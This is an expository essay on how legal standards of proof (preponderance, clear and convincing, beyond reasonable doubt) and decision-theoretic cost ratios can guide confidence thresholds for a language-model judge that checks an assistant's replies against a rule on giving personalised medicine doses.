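# Legal standards of proof as models for confidence thresholds in automated compliance verdicts

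## Standards of proof and automated compliance verdicts

A standard of proof is how strong evidence must be before a decision-maker may treat a disputed claim as true. Courts in the United States use three main standards (preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt) and require more proof where a mistaken finding would do more harm. Companies that run AI systems can face a similar choice when they use a language-model judge, meaning a language model that decides whether a text or an action complies with a rule written in ordinary language. The judge's answers will often be uncertain, so someone must decide how much confidence to require before an answer counts as a finding that someone broke the rule. The legal standards are an obvious place to look for guidance because courts have had to justify them publicly.

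### Burden and standard

Everyday speech confuses the burden of proof with the standard of proof. In law, the standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, and the burden of proof is the duty to meet that standard. The side with the burden loses if its evidence falls short. A plaintiff suing over an unpaid invoice and a prosecutor both carry a burden, but the prosecutor must meet a much higher standard. The burden does not always fall on whoever brought the case. For example, an employer that denies workers overtime pay on the ground that they are legally exempt must prove the exemption, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025).

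*Microsoft v. i4i* (2011) shows the difference between who must prove a claim and how strong the proof must be. By statute, anyone who challenges a patent as invalid must prove it, but the statute does not state how strong the proof must be. i4i had sued Microsoft over the way Word edited documents. Microsoft answered that the patent was invalid because i4i had sold a program containing the same invention more than a year before applying for the patent. The program's source code no longer existed, so the jury had mostly the word of its two inventors, who denied Microsoft's claim. With so little evidence, the choice of standard could well decide the case. Microsoft wanted the jury to decide on a preponderance of the evidence, at least for evidence that the patent examiners had never seen. The trial judge required clear and convincing evidence, and the jury found that Microsoft had not produced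 it. The Supreme Court agreed with the judge because Congress had written that a patent is "presumed valid", a phrase to which earlier courts had already attached the higher standard.

### The three standards

Preponderance of the evidence is the ordinary standard in civil litigation. The side with the burden of proof wins if the judge or jury believes its claim is more probable than not. The typical case is a dispute over money between private parties. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Carrera*, treated any stricter standard as an exception that requires a statute, the Constitution or some other special ground.

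Clear and convincing evidence is the intermediate standard. Some courts use it for accusations of fraud, where a wrong finding harms the defendant's reputation as well as their finances. The Supreme Court has also required it, or a close variant, before the government may deport someone, take away their citizenship, commit them indefinitely to a mental hospital or end their legal rights as a parent.

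Criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The demand for stronger proof in criminal cases is ancient, but lawyers seem to have settled on that wording only around 1798. None of the three standards has an official percentage.

### How the Court shares out the risk of error

In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a New York judge's finding that a 12-year-old boy had gone into a locker and taken $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases. The boy's lawyer objected that the evidence did not prove the theft beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed but made the finding anyway. The boy went to a training school for an initial 18 months, which the state could extend a year at a time until he turned 18, for a possible total of six years.

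Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up the crime, for children as for adults. He reasoned that a defendant could lose his liberty and would certainly be stigmatized by a conviction, and that the public has to be able to trust that courts do not condemn innocent people. New York's highest court had called the difference between this standard and preponderance of the evidence "tenuous". Brennan disagreed, noting that the trial judge had convicted on a preponderance and conceded that he might not have done so under the stricter standard.

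Justice Harlan agreed with the result but wrote separately, and later majorities adopted his account of what a standard of proof is for. He reasoned that a judge or jury cannot be certain what happened. They can only believe, more or less strongly, that something probably happened, and a standard of proof is society's instruction about how strong that belief should be. They will therefore sometimes convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. A higher standard makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so the choice of standard should reflect how bad each mistake is compared with the other. In a suit over money the two are about equally bad, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. In a criminal trial, Harlan thought a false conviction far worse than a false acquittal. Justice Black dissented on the ground that the Constitution nowhere mentions reasonable doubt and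 that judges had no authority to add it. His objection concerns who may set the standard and does not affect Harlan's reasoning about how to choose one.

Nine years later, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court chose a standard of proof between those two for civil commitment. Frank Addington had a long history of mental illness, and his mother petitioned a Texas court to commit him to a state hospital indefinitely. He conceded the illness and disputed only that he was probably dangerous. The Court rejected both the preponderance standard, which the Texas Supreme Court had approved, and the criminal standard, which Addington wanted. Chief Justice Burger, who had dissented in *Winship*, wrote the opinion, and no justice dissented.

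His argument against the preponderance standard follows Harlan's. Everyone behaves oddly at some time, so a jury applying that standard could commit a person because of a few isolated incidents. The individual has so much more to lose than the state that the two should not share the risk of error equally.

Burger's reasons for not requiring the criminal standard are more useful for setting a threshold. Doctors, relatives and friends continue to observe a patient after commitment, so they have repeated chances to correct a wrongful one. Failing to commit a seriously ill person also harms that person, who is hardly free without treatment. These two reasons concern the consequences of mistakes, while the third concerns whether the available evidence can meet the standard at all. If it cannot, adopting that standard means never acting. Psychiatric diagnosis depends so much on interpretation that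 the state might never be able to prove illness and danger beyond a reasonable doubt, however ill the person was.

A change in the likelihood of error can also change the standard of proof. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed people acquitted by reason of insanity to be committed on a preponderance of the evidence. Their confinement was as indefinite as Addington's, but after such a verdict there was little or no reason to fear that a court would mistake mere eccentricity for illness.

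The third case, *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), concerned a New York law that let the state permanently end a parent's rights in a child after proving "permanent neglect" by a preponderance of the evidence. John and Annie Santosky had three children in foster care. The state's first attempt to end their rights failed for lack of proof, and its second succeeded. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the state needed at least clear and convincing evidence. Justice Blackmun noted that New York already required this standard for traffic infractions. He reasoned that if a court wrongly leaves the parents' rights in place, the child remains in an uneasy status quo and the state may try again, but if it wrongly ends them, it permanently destroys a family. He also thought mistakes likely, because the test for neglect was vague enough to let in a judge's own values, and because the state had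 far more money and its own caseworkers as witnesses.

Two other points in the case bear on automated verdicts. Blackmun refused to let courts pick the standard case by case. He held that it must be fixed in advance for a whole class of proceedings, so that the parties and the judge know at the outset how the risk of error falls. He also rejected Justice Rehnquist's argument in dissent that New York's other safeguards might make up for a low standard. Blackmun replied that notice, lawyers and hearings bring information to the judge but don't determine how sure the judge must be after hearing it. Similarly, a company can give its language-model judge longer records and better instructions without having decided how sure the model must be.

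The law often sorts cases into broad classes when it sets standards of proof. In *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, the philosopher Lewis Ross notes that civil courts may apply the same standard, the balance of probabilities (the British name for preponderance), to a dispute over an overgrown garden hedge and to the removal of a child at risk from home. Criminal courts use reasonable doubt for both war crimes and petty theft. Ross finds this hard to defend. People may well prefer letting ten murderers go free to executing one innocent person, but they would hardly prefer letting ten petty thieves go free to wrongly fining one person £100 for stealing a chocolate bar.

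### What a language-model judge decides

A company might have an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. One of its rules is that the assistant must not give a customer a personalised dose of a prescription medicine. Before each reply goes out, a language-model judge receives the rule, the conversation so far and the draft reply, and returns a compliance verdict. The verdict is a flag if the judge classifies the reply as breaking the rule and a pass if it classifies the reply as compliant.

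Some replies are easy to judge for compliance. A customer asks how to store her tablets, and the assistant tells her to keep them dry. Another gives her weight and kidney results, and the assistant tells her how many milligrams to take tonight. A third mentions that she is 74, and the assistant quotes the leaflet's starting range for people over 65. Careful people could disagree about this last reply, because the range is public information but is also the one that applies to her.

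The judge can make either of the two errors Harlan described. A false violation flag, the counterpart of a false conviction, marks a reply as a violation when it kept the rule. The customer loses an answer she was entitled to and may turn to a worse source. A false pass, the counterpart of a false acquittal, marks a reply as compliant when it broke the rule, so a customer here may take the wrong amount of a medicine.

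The parallel with criminal trials is imperfect for false passes. Ross argues that a harsh punishment should raise the criminal standard, but that the danger of a guilty person offending again should not lower it, because an acquittal declares only that the evidence does not justify blame and punishment. A pass verdict also sends the reply to the customer, including any harmful content. So even if Ross is right about criminal trials, the company has to account for the harm of false passes.

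To choose deliberately between the two errors, the company needs the judge to give a violation probability, *p*, rather than just a yes or a no. This is the probability, given all the evidence, that the reply broke the rule. The system then flags every reply for which *p* is at or above a threshold, *p\**.

Courts have never had such a number. Harlan quoted John Wigmore's treatise on evidence, which said that nobody had yet found a way to measure the intensity of human belief. Burger wrote in *Addington* that the U.S. Supreme Court knew of no study comparing how juries apply all three standards, and that the standards' effect might be unknowable. A language model can produce a number on request, but the number is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match frequencies. For example, of all the replies to which it gives an 80 percent probability of being violations,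 about 80 percent should be violations. People can check this by labelling a sample of replies themselves and comparing the share of violations with the model's probabilities.

In an invented example, a calibrated judge sorts 1,000 replies into three groups. It gives 900 replies a 2 percent probability of being a violation, 60 a 30 percent probability and 40 an 80 percent probability. The expected number of violations is 18 in the first group, 18 in the second and 32 in the third, for a total of 68. How many of these the company catches depends on where it sets the threshold.

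| Threshold *p\** | Replies flagged | False violation flags | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 100 | 50 | 18 |
| 50 percent | 40 | 8 | 36 |
| 90 percent | 0 | 0 | 68 |

The table illustrates Harlan's trade-off. The 90 percent row also illustrates Burger's worry about psychiatric proof, because that threshold sounds careful but, with this judge, leaves the rule unenforced.

Calibration alone does not make a judge useful. A judge that gave every reply a probability of 6.8 percent would be calibrated on these 1,000 replies but could not distinguish violations from harmless replies. A judge can also distinguish them well but assign the wrong probabilities. If only half of the replies it marks at 80 percent are violations, a company that sets its threshold at 75 percent, believing that this requires strong proof, will be wrong about half of those replies.

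A company cannot avoid choosing a threshold by asking the judge model for a verdict without a probability. The model still flags some doubtful replies and passes others, so it behaves as if it had a threshold, but one that nobody chose or can see directly. For the dosing rule, the company therefore has to state how probable it must be that a reply contains a personalised dose before the system acts.

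## What numbers judges and jurors give to the legal standards

The three main standards have no official percentages, so researchers have been asking judges and jurors since the late 1960s what figures they have in mind. Judges' average figure for criminal proof has barely changed since then, but individual judges disagree widely, and jurors often give different figures.

### Surveys of judges

Rita Simon of the University of Illinois mailed a questionnaire to 1,200 state and federal trial judges, and about a third replied. She asked how probable it had to be that a defendant committed the act before they would find him guilty, and what probability they attached to a preponderance of the evidence. They answered on a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) gives the full distribution of the answers. The average for criminal proof was 8.9,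 but the answers varied widely. Of the 347 judges whose answers appear, 106 chose 10, 133 chose 8.5 to 9.5, and 108 chose 8 or lower. For preponderance the average was 6.1, and more than half the judges chose 5.5.

For *Burdens of Proof*, McCauliff (1982) asked every federal district and circuit judge and the justices of the Supreme Court to give a figure between 0 and 100 percent for each of nine legal phrases, and 195 of them returned the questionnaire. Some of the answers suggest that the judges understood the question in different ways. Of the 171 who gave a figure for reasonable doubt, 21 wrote 100 percent, and one of them explained that no reasonable doubt may remain. That is correct as law, but McCauliff was asking how probable guilt must be. The judges also gave "more probable than not" an average of 52.6 percent and preponderance an average of 55.3 percent, although the first phrase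 is the definition of the second.

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (*Judicature*, 2016) reports the most recent of these surveys. Between December 2007 and April 2012, 124 judges at training conferences, all but three of them from state trial courts, gave percentages for six standards in steps of five points. Three of the standards apply before trial. Reasonable articulable suspicion allows the police to stop someone briefly, and probable cause allows them to arrest or search. Substantial probability is part of the test some courts use to decide whether to hold an arrested person in jail until trial.

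The table compares the averages from the three surveys, with Simon's scores converted to percentages. The last column gives the 2016 survey's standard deviation, which measures how far a typical answer lies from the average.

| Standard | Simon and Mahan | McCauliff | 2016 survey | Standard deviation, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | not asked | 29.6 | 42.1 | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | not asked | 44.5 | 49.7 | 16.6 |
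| Preponderance of the evidence | 61 | 55.3 | 54.4 | 5.4 |
| Substantial probability | not asked | not asked | 55.3 | 17.6 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | not asked | 75.0 | 73.4 | 10.6 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 89 | 90.3 | 90.1 | 7.0 |

The 124 judges were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to reach rather than at random. Nearly everyone at the conferences answered, but judges who attend conferences may differ from those who don't. Simon approached far more judges, but two-thirds never replied, so that sample may not be representative either. Still, three groups of judges, questioned in different ways over some forty years, all put criminal proof at about 90 percent on average. In the 2016 survey, judges' answers varied little with whether they were elected or appointed, or with how long they had served.

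The average of about 55 percent for preponderance may partly reflect the answer scales. On a scale with five-point steps, 55 is the first option above 50. Judge Jack Weinstein polled the ten judges of his federal court, the Eastern District of New York, and reported their answers in *United States v. Fatico* (1978). They seem to have been free to write any figure, and for preponderance all ten wrote 51 percent, 50.1 percent or "50+".

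The standard deviations are large enough that an average is a poor guide to any one judge's threshold. If the answers followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the 2016 judges would put clear and convincing evidence between 63 and 84 percent. A case at 75 percent would satisfy some of them and not others, although all of them would say they were applying the same standard. Judges disagreed even more about the three standards for decisions before trial, which juries never apply.

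Probable cause is legally a lower standard than preponderance, and the District of Columbia Court of Appeals has said that an officer's belief need not be more likely true than false. Yet the 124 judges gave the two standards similar averages, 49.7 percent for probable cause and 54.4 percent for preponderance. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* concludes that judges are conflating the two and suggests that the misleading name "probable cause" may be partly responsible. Judges also differ widely over probable cause. Of the 166 federal judges who gave McCauliff a figure for it, 36 put it above 50 percent and 34 put it at 30 percent or lower. The same facts could therefore justify a search before one judge and not before another.

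### Jurors' figures

Simon and Mahan put much the same questions to 69 people on jury duty in Champaign County, Illinois, and to 88 sociology students. The participants first listened to a recording of a homicide trial and deliberated in groups of about six. The jurors' average for criminal proof was 7.9 out of 10, a point below the judges'. Their average for preponderance was 7.7, far above the judges' 6.1. (The 2016 article gives 7.3, but that is the figure jurors attributed to a jury, not their own.) By these averages, the jurors would have demanded nearly as much proof from someone suing over a debt as from a prosecutor. The medians are further apart, at 8.6 and 7.5, because a minority of jurors gave very low figures for criminal proof, which pulled down that average.

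Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a judge, suggested that jurors set the civil standard so high because the only standard they had heard of was reasonable doubt, which they knew from television. He recommended telling civil juries explicitly that reasonable doubt applies to criminal cases, and that the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The jurors also required less proof for minor crimes. They required 8.6 out of 10 for murder and 7.4 for petty larceny, while the judges' averages differed less, at 9.2 and 8.7. These jurors would partly agree with Ross, who objects to applying one standard to both crimes.

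Other studies have produced lower and higher figures. Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick (1996) recruited 480 adults eligible for jury service, divided them into juries of six and gave them different instructions on reasonable doubt. According to *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, they put the prosecution's burden at only 61 percent. Some juries convicted on weak evidence, and Horowitz and Kirkpatrick wondered whether their instructions had failed or whether jurors had come to accept less proof over time. In a separate opinion in the Second Circuit's *Vargas v. Keane* (1996), Weinstein reported a small survey of jurors whose average answers ranged from 79.4 to 93.9 percent, depending on how the instruction described reasonable doubt. He cautioned that the sample was too small to settle anything.

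Harry Saunders (2005) trained 130 college-educated business people in probability and then asked them about reasonable doubt. Their answers still ranged from 50 to 99.9 percent. Two juries that understood the standard differently could therefore reach opposite verdicts on identical facts. Saunders thought this variation unconstitutional and argued that equal treatment under the law requires courts to state a number.

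### What happens when the instruction contains a number

Dorothy Kagehiro and W. Clark Stanton (1985) tested whether a judge's instructions can make jurors apply the intended standard. They gave definitions of the standards to students acting as jurors in mock trials. Changing the standard had no effect on verdicts when the definitions used the ordinary legal wording. But when the definitions stated the standard as 51, 71 or 91 percent, the side with the burden of proof won less often as the percentage rose.

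*Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review article in *Psychological Science*, reports the same pattern across several comparisons and reports that a definition combining the number with the legal wording worked. The suggested reason is that everyone knows the ends of the percentage scale. A juror who hears "71 percent" can tell that it lies well above an even chance and well short of certainty, but a juror who has never heard of the other two standards can't place "clear and convincing" in the same way.

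The wording of an instruction can still affect verdicts. Norbert Kerr and colleagues (1976) told some of their 645 student jurors that a reasonable doubt was essentially any doubt at all, told others that it had to be a substantial doubt, and gave the rest no definition. Those who heard "any doubt" were the least likely to convict. That wording is much blunter than the usual legal formula, which may explain its effect. All these experiments used mock trials, and often students, so nobody's liberty or money depended on the verdicts. They are better evidence of how people understand instructions than of how often real juries convict.

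Research on climate reports shows that assigning an official number to a phrase does not help much if readers see only the phrase. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 percent. When David Budescu, Han-Hui Por and Stephen Broomell (2012) asked 556 people what such phrases meant, the answers for "very likely" fell between 65 and 75 percent. They found that readers understood best when a report gave the phrase and the number together.

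### Stated figures and actual verdicts

Questionnaires record the figure that people say they use, but researchers have to look at decisions to find the figure they actually use. If a juror thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the defendant did it and votes to convict, the standard she applied was no higher than 70 percent, whatever she says about reasonable doubt. If she had voted to acquit, her standard would have been higher than 70 percent. One verdict gives only an upper or a lower limit, so working out her standard with any precision would take many cases.

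Simon and Mahan asked about half of their jurors for a verdict and then a probability of guilt, and the rest for the same answers in the opposite order. Before deliberation, jurors who voted guilty put the probability at 7.8 out of 10 on average in the verdict-first group, but at only 6.8 in the probability-first group. When later asked how probable guilt had to be for a conviction, jurors gave an average answer of 7.9. Some jurors therefore seem to have voted to convict on less proof than jurors typically claim to need.

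The comparison is loose because the 7.9 is an average over all the jurors, and those who acquitted may have been stricter than those who convicted. Also, only about a dozen people in the probability-first group voted guilty.

The order of the questions also seemed to affect the verdicts. Of the jurors who gave a verdict first, 51 percent voted guilty, compared with 38 percent of those who gave a probability first. Among the students the shares were 20 and 9 percent. Simon and Mahan had not expected this and suggested that translating a belief into a number makes people more cautious. The groups were small enough for chance to explain either difference, but the same pattern appeared among both jurors and students, and again after deliberation. If the effect is real, a researcher who asks for a probability in order to explain a verdict may change the verdict.

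Judges' accounts of their own standards may also be unreliable for another reason. Barbara Underwood, a law professor, suggested in 1977 that the judges in Simon's survey may have stated what they took to be correct legal doctrine instead of what they did in court. McCauliff objected that Underwood offered no grounds for this, and pointed out that the judges gave almost identical answers about their own standard, a jury's, and a judge's in a trial without a jury. This does not answer Underwood, because judges who were reciting doctrine would also have given the same answer three times.

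### The courts' quarrel over numbers

A trial judge found a boy guilty of robbery when the only evidence connecting him to it was an identification by the victim, who rated her certainty "seven or eight" on a scale of one to ten. A group of young men had robbed her, Michal Freedhoff, on a street in Washington, D.C., shortly after midnight in August 1998. Nearly a month later, a detective showed her nine photographs, and she picked out the boy, then 16, among others. She gave the rating when the detective asked how certain she was, and she repeated it at trial.

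The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed that finding by two votes to one in *In re As.H.* Schwelb (2004), writing for the majority, took Freedhoff's answer to mean a 20 to 30 percent chance that the boy was innocent and held that this much doubt is reasonable doubt as a matter of law. He cited Weinstein's poll and a summary of Simon's survey, which he said showed that very few judges, if any, would accept 80 percent as proof beyond a reasonable doubt and that none would accept 70. The survey's full results contradict this, since 108 of the 347 judges put criminal proof at 8 out of 10 or lower, and 27 of those put it at 7 or lower.

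Judge Michael Farrell dissented and called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". He argued that equally convinced people may choose different numbers, and that one person may choose different numbers from one moment to the next. Freedhoff had also said that she was "very certain", and she may have thought that anything above eight meant absolute certainty, which the law does not require. Farrell added that if she had rated herself five points higher, at 85 percent, she would have been well within the range of Weinstein's poll. Schwelb agreed that reasonable doubt resists quantification in general, but he thought that a sole witness this unsure could not support a conviction.

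Schwelb's reasoning has a weak step even if his result was right. He treated Freedhoff's certainty as the probability that the boy was guilty, but a judge must also consider how reliable the witness is. She had seen strangers at night, under stress, and could barely describe them, so the probability of guilt may have been lower than the number she gave.

Farrell's objection is strong in court because nobody can collect a hundred identifications that Freedhoff rated "seven or eight" and count how many were correct. A language-model judge gives thousands of verdicts, so a company can run that check on it using the labelled replies described earlier.

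Weinstein was more willing than most judges to use numbers. Daniel Fatico had pleaded guilty in a hijacking case, and the government wanted a harsher sentence because it believed he belonged to the Gambino crime family. Weinstein required the government to prove membership by "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", a stricter version of the intermediate standard, and suggested that this meant a probability above 80 percent. Seven government agents, relying on 17 informants, testified that Fatico was a member. Weinstein found the probability to be at least 80 percent and estimated that the finding would probably add five years to Fatico's time in prison.

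Weinstein suggested 95 percent or more for reasonable doubt, but his colleagues' figures in the *Fatico* poll were often lower. Nine of the ten judges gave a figure, ranging from 76 to 95 percent. One judge put clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence at 90 percent and reasonable doubt at 85, which reverses the legal order of the two.

Weinstein thought this disagreement changed few verdicts, because in most trials guilt is either so clear or so doubtful that the exact figure is irrelevant. He guessed from experience that reading the standard as 80, 90, 95 or 99 percent makes a difference in no more than one case in ten. In a later case, *United States v. Copeland* (2005), he defended putting a percentage on another legal standard for the sake of uniformity, but conceded that the figure was "somewhat arbitrary".

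In *United States v. Hall* (Kanne, 1988), two people convicted of a cocaine conspiracy appealed, partly because they objected to the trial judge's definition of reasonable doubt. In a separate opinion, Judge Richard Posner wrote that numerical estimates help investors, gamblers and scientists but are "not likely to be helpful in the setting of jury deliberations". He could accept telling jurors to set aside unreasonable doubts, but not asking them whether the probability of guilt was above 75, 95 or 99 percent.

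Posner was willing to think about the legal system in numbers. As a professor in 1973, he pointed out that a standard of proof high enough to rule out every false conviction would also rule out every true one. Someone can consistently use probabilities to choose a standard and still doubt that jurors can apply probabilities themselves.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court where Posner sat, still does not allow judges or lawyers to define reasonable doubt for jurors, whether in numbers or in words. It made the ban explicit in *United States v. Alt* (2023). Buisman (2024) argues in *Definite Convictions* that this harms defendants, because psychological research increasingly suggests that jurors who hear no definition convict when they are not certain enough.

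Most judges seem to share Posner's reluctance. In Simon's survey, more than nine in ten rejected having jurors estimate a probability and letting the court turn it into a verdict. Some judges wrote to McCauliff that percentages were mechanical, too theoretical or not how judges think.

Niall (2025), in *Lessons in Mathematics*, gives a moral reason for the same position. In this speech Niall, the Chief Justice of the Australian state of Victoria, argues that putting a number on reasonable doubt would mean openly tolerating the wrongful conviction of a certain percentage of people. A finding of guilt needs moral authority, which in his view comes from a person whom the evidence has actually persuaded. He does not claim that courts avoid wrongful convictions now. This is a serious argument about publicly condemning someone, but it has less force for a company that withholds an assistant's reply.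 The company accuses no customer of a crime, and it would still be applying a threshold even if it never stated one.

### Choosing a figure from a range

A legal phrase gives a company a range of possible thresholds. The range is narrowest for preponderance, which means anything over 50 percent, and judges' averages lie between about 54 and 61. The jurors' average of 77 is better read as a sign that the phrase confuses people than as an alternative value. For clear and convincing evidence, most judges' figures fall between about 60 and 85 percent, with averages near 75. For reasonable doubt, most fall between 80 and 100, with averages near 90. A threshold of 100 percent is useless for the reason Posner gave. Because the upper two ranges overlap, an engineer told to require "clear and convincing" proof could set a higher threshold than a colleague told to require proof "beyond a reasonable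 doubt".

The company should therefore write down its own number beside the phrase and present it as its own choice. It can test how much the choice matters by trying other figures from the same range on labelled replies. In the dosing example above, no reply had a violation probability between 30 and 80 percent, so thresholds of 60 and 75 percent would flag the same 40 replies. Raising the threshold to 85 percent, which some judges would still call clear and convincing evidence, would flag none. The choice among these figures depends on how much harm a false violation flag does compared with a false pass, so the surveys cannot settle it.

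## Calculating a threshold from the costs of the two errors

A company that has put a cost on each error can calculate its threshold with a little algebra. Let C_FP be the cost of a false violation flag (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a false pass (a false negative). Assume for now that correct verdicts cost nothing.

If the system flags a reply, it makes a mistake only if the reply kept the rule. The probability of that is 1 − *p*, so flagging costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average. If the system passes the reply, it makes a mistake only if the reply broke the rule, so passing costs *p* × C_FN on average. Flagging costs no more than passing when

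(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN.

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ *p* × (C_FP + C_FN). Dividing both sides by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

*p\** = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the unit of cost doesn't matter. If a false violation flag is *r* times as costly as a false pass, the threshold is *r* / (1 + *r*). In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) uses this fact to argue that the high stakes of criminal trials don't justify the criminal standard, though they are a common defence of it. High stakes make false acquittals worse too, and multiplying both costs by the same number doesn't change the threshold.

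### Kaplan and the equal-cost case

The law professor John Kaplan applied this rule to trials in a 1968 *Stanford Law Review* article. He borrowed it from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

Ligertwood (1976), in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, sets out Kaplan's version step by step. Kaplan wrote Di for the harm of convicting an innocent person and Dg for the harm of acquitting a guilty one, and concluded that a jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 1 / (1 + Dg/Di). This is the same formula with the top and bottom divided by C_FP. Justice Harlan cited Kaplan's article in *Winship* two years after it was published, so the U.S. Supreme Court's later account of standards of proof was probably influenced in part by this formula.

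When the two errors are equally harmful, the formula gives a threshold of one half, which is the preponderance standard. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on Kaplan's article suggest why equal harm is plausible in an injury suit. Somebody has to bear the loss, so wrongly refusing compensation leaves it with the victim, just as wrongly awarding compensation puts it on the defendant. In a criminal case, by contrast, declining to punish the defendant does not punish someone else. Ligertwood's example of equal harm is a car accident in which both drivers are insured, where a mistake either way does about the same harm.

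Kaplow thinks courts and textbooks have defended the 50 percent figure poorly. Their main argument is that civil cases lack the special features of criminal ones, and he suspects that much of the figure's appeal comes from its being the only number between 0 and 100 that stands out. A company could make the same mistake by setting its threshold at 50 percent because that looks neutral. It would then be treating a needless refusal as exactly as bad as a wrong dose of medicine.

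### One reply, two thresholds

When the system flags a reply about medicines, the company could block it and suggest that the customer ask a pharmacist. Suppose the company thinks letting through a reply with a personalised dose is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, so that C_FP is 1 and C_FN is 10. The threshold is then 1/11, so the company should block any reply with at least a 9.1 percent chance of containing a personalised dose.

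Suppose the judge assigns a 30 percent probability of violation to the reply that quotes the leaflet's starting range to a 74-year-old. Sending the reply has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10, or 3. Blocking it has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1, or 0.7. The company should block the reply, even though it probably followed the rule.

The company could also close the customer's account, on the suspicion that she is using the assistant to avoid seeing a doctor. If the closure were a mistake, she would lose the record of her past orders and her repeat prescriptions. Wrongly leaving the account open does much less harm, because the company can still block any later reply. If C_FP is now 10 and C_FN is 1, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.909. For the same reply, closing the account has an expected cost of 7 and leaving it open a cost of 0.3. On the same evidence, the company should therefore block the reply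 but leave the account open, because the costs of a mistake are different for the two decisions.

Kaplow's comparison with medicine makes acting on a 9.1 percent chance look more ordinary than it may to someone who has trials in mind. A doctor deciding on surgery weighs what it does for patients who have the disease against what it does to those who don't, rather than asking whether the patient is more likely than not to have the disease. A cheap and harmless treatment for a deadly disease can be worth giving even when the probability of disease is low.

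The table gives the total cost of each threshold for the 1,000 replies from the earlier example (900 at 2 percent, 60 at 30 percent and 40 at 80 percent), assuming that each reply went to a different customer.

| Replies flagged | False violation flags | False passes | Total cost if a flag blocks the reply | Total cost if a flag closes the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 230 | 518 |
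| 40 | 8 | 36 | 368 | 116 |
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 680 | 68 |

For blocking, the threshold of 9.1 percent, which flags 100 replies, results in the least harm from errors of the three options. For closing accounts, the least harmful threshold is 90.9 percent, which flags none. That threshold is high because wrongly closing an account is treated as ten times as bad as missing a violation, and the judge's confidence never reaches it. Closing no accounts is therefore justified, even though it can look like a failure to enforce the rule.

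### The cost ratios behind the legal standards

The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who uses a threshold of *p\** is acting as if the cost ratio were *p\** / (1 − *p\**). The table applies this to the average figures that 124 judges gave in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*.

| Standard | Judges' average, percent | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4 | 1.2 |
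| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4 | 2.8 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.1 | 9.1 |

An engineer told to require "clear and convincing" proof can use the last column to ask whether a false violation flag is about three times as bad as a false pass. For blocking a reply about doses, it clearly isn't. Even reasonable suspicion, the lowest standard in that survey, averaged 42.1 percent, which implies a cost ratio of 0.7. The company's ratio for blocking is 0.1, so all the legal standards would be too strict.

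These ratios assume that judges choose their percentages by weighing the costs of the two errors, and nothing in the survey shows that they do. The ratio rises steeply as the threshold nears 100 percent. A threshold of 90 percent implies a ratio of 9, 95 percent implies 19, and 99 percent implies 99. For reasonable doubt, a judge one standard deviation below the average would be at 83.1 percent, with a ratio of 4.9, and a judge one standard deviation above it would be at 97.1 percent, with a ratio of 33. Judges whose percentages are fairly close could therefore disagree greatly about how bad a false conviction is.

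### When correct verdicts have value too

Correct verdicts also have consequences. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, gives the fuller formula, which assigns a value *U* to each of the four possible outcomes of a trial. For compliance verdicts it becomes

*p\** = [*U*(correct pass) − *U*(false flag)] / ([*U*(correct pass) − *U*(false flag)] + [*U*(correct flag) − *U*(false pass)]).

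This formula has the same form as the short one, but C_FP is now the difference in value between the right and wrong verdicts on a reply that kept the rule, and C_FN is the same difference for a reply that broke it. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, insists on using these differences because a scale of value has no natural zero. He compares it with temperature, where ratios are meaningful only on a scale such as Kelvin that starts at absolute zero.

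Suppose the company set the cost of a false flag at 1 because refusals annoy people, and forgot that the customer also loses a useful answer. If it values that answer at 4, a correct pass is worth 4 and a false flag −1, so C_FP is 5. With a false pass still at −10 and a correct flag at 0, the threshold rises from 0.091 to 5/15, or 0.333. The system would now send the 60 replies at 30 percent. But a correct flag may also be valuable, for instance because some of the customers who go to a pharmacist learn that two of their medicines don't mix. If a correct flag is worth 5 on average, C_FN is 15, the threshold drops to 0.25, and the system blocks the 60 replies again. The company has to be careful not to count the same loss as both a cost of the false flag and a benefit of the correct pass.

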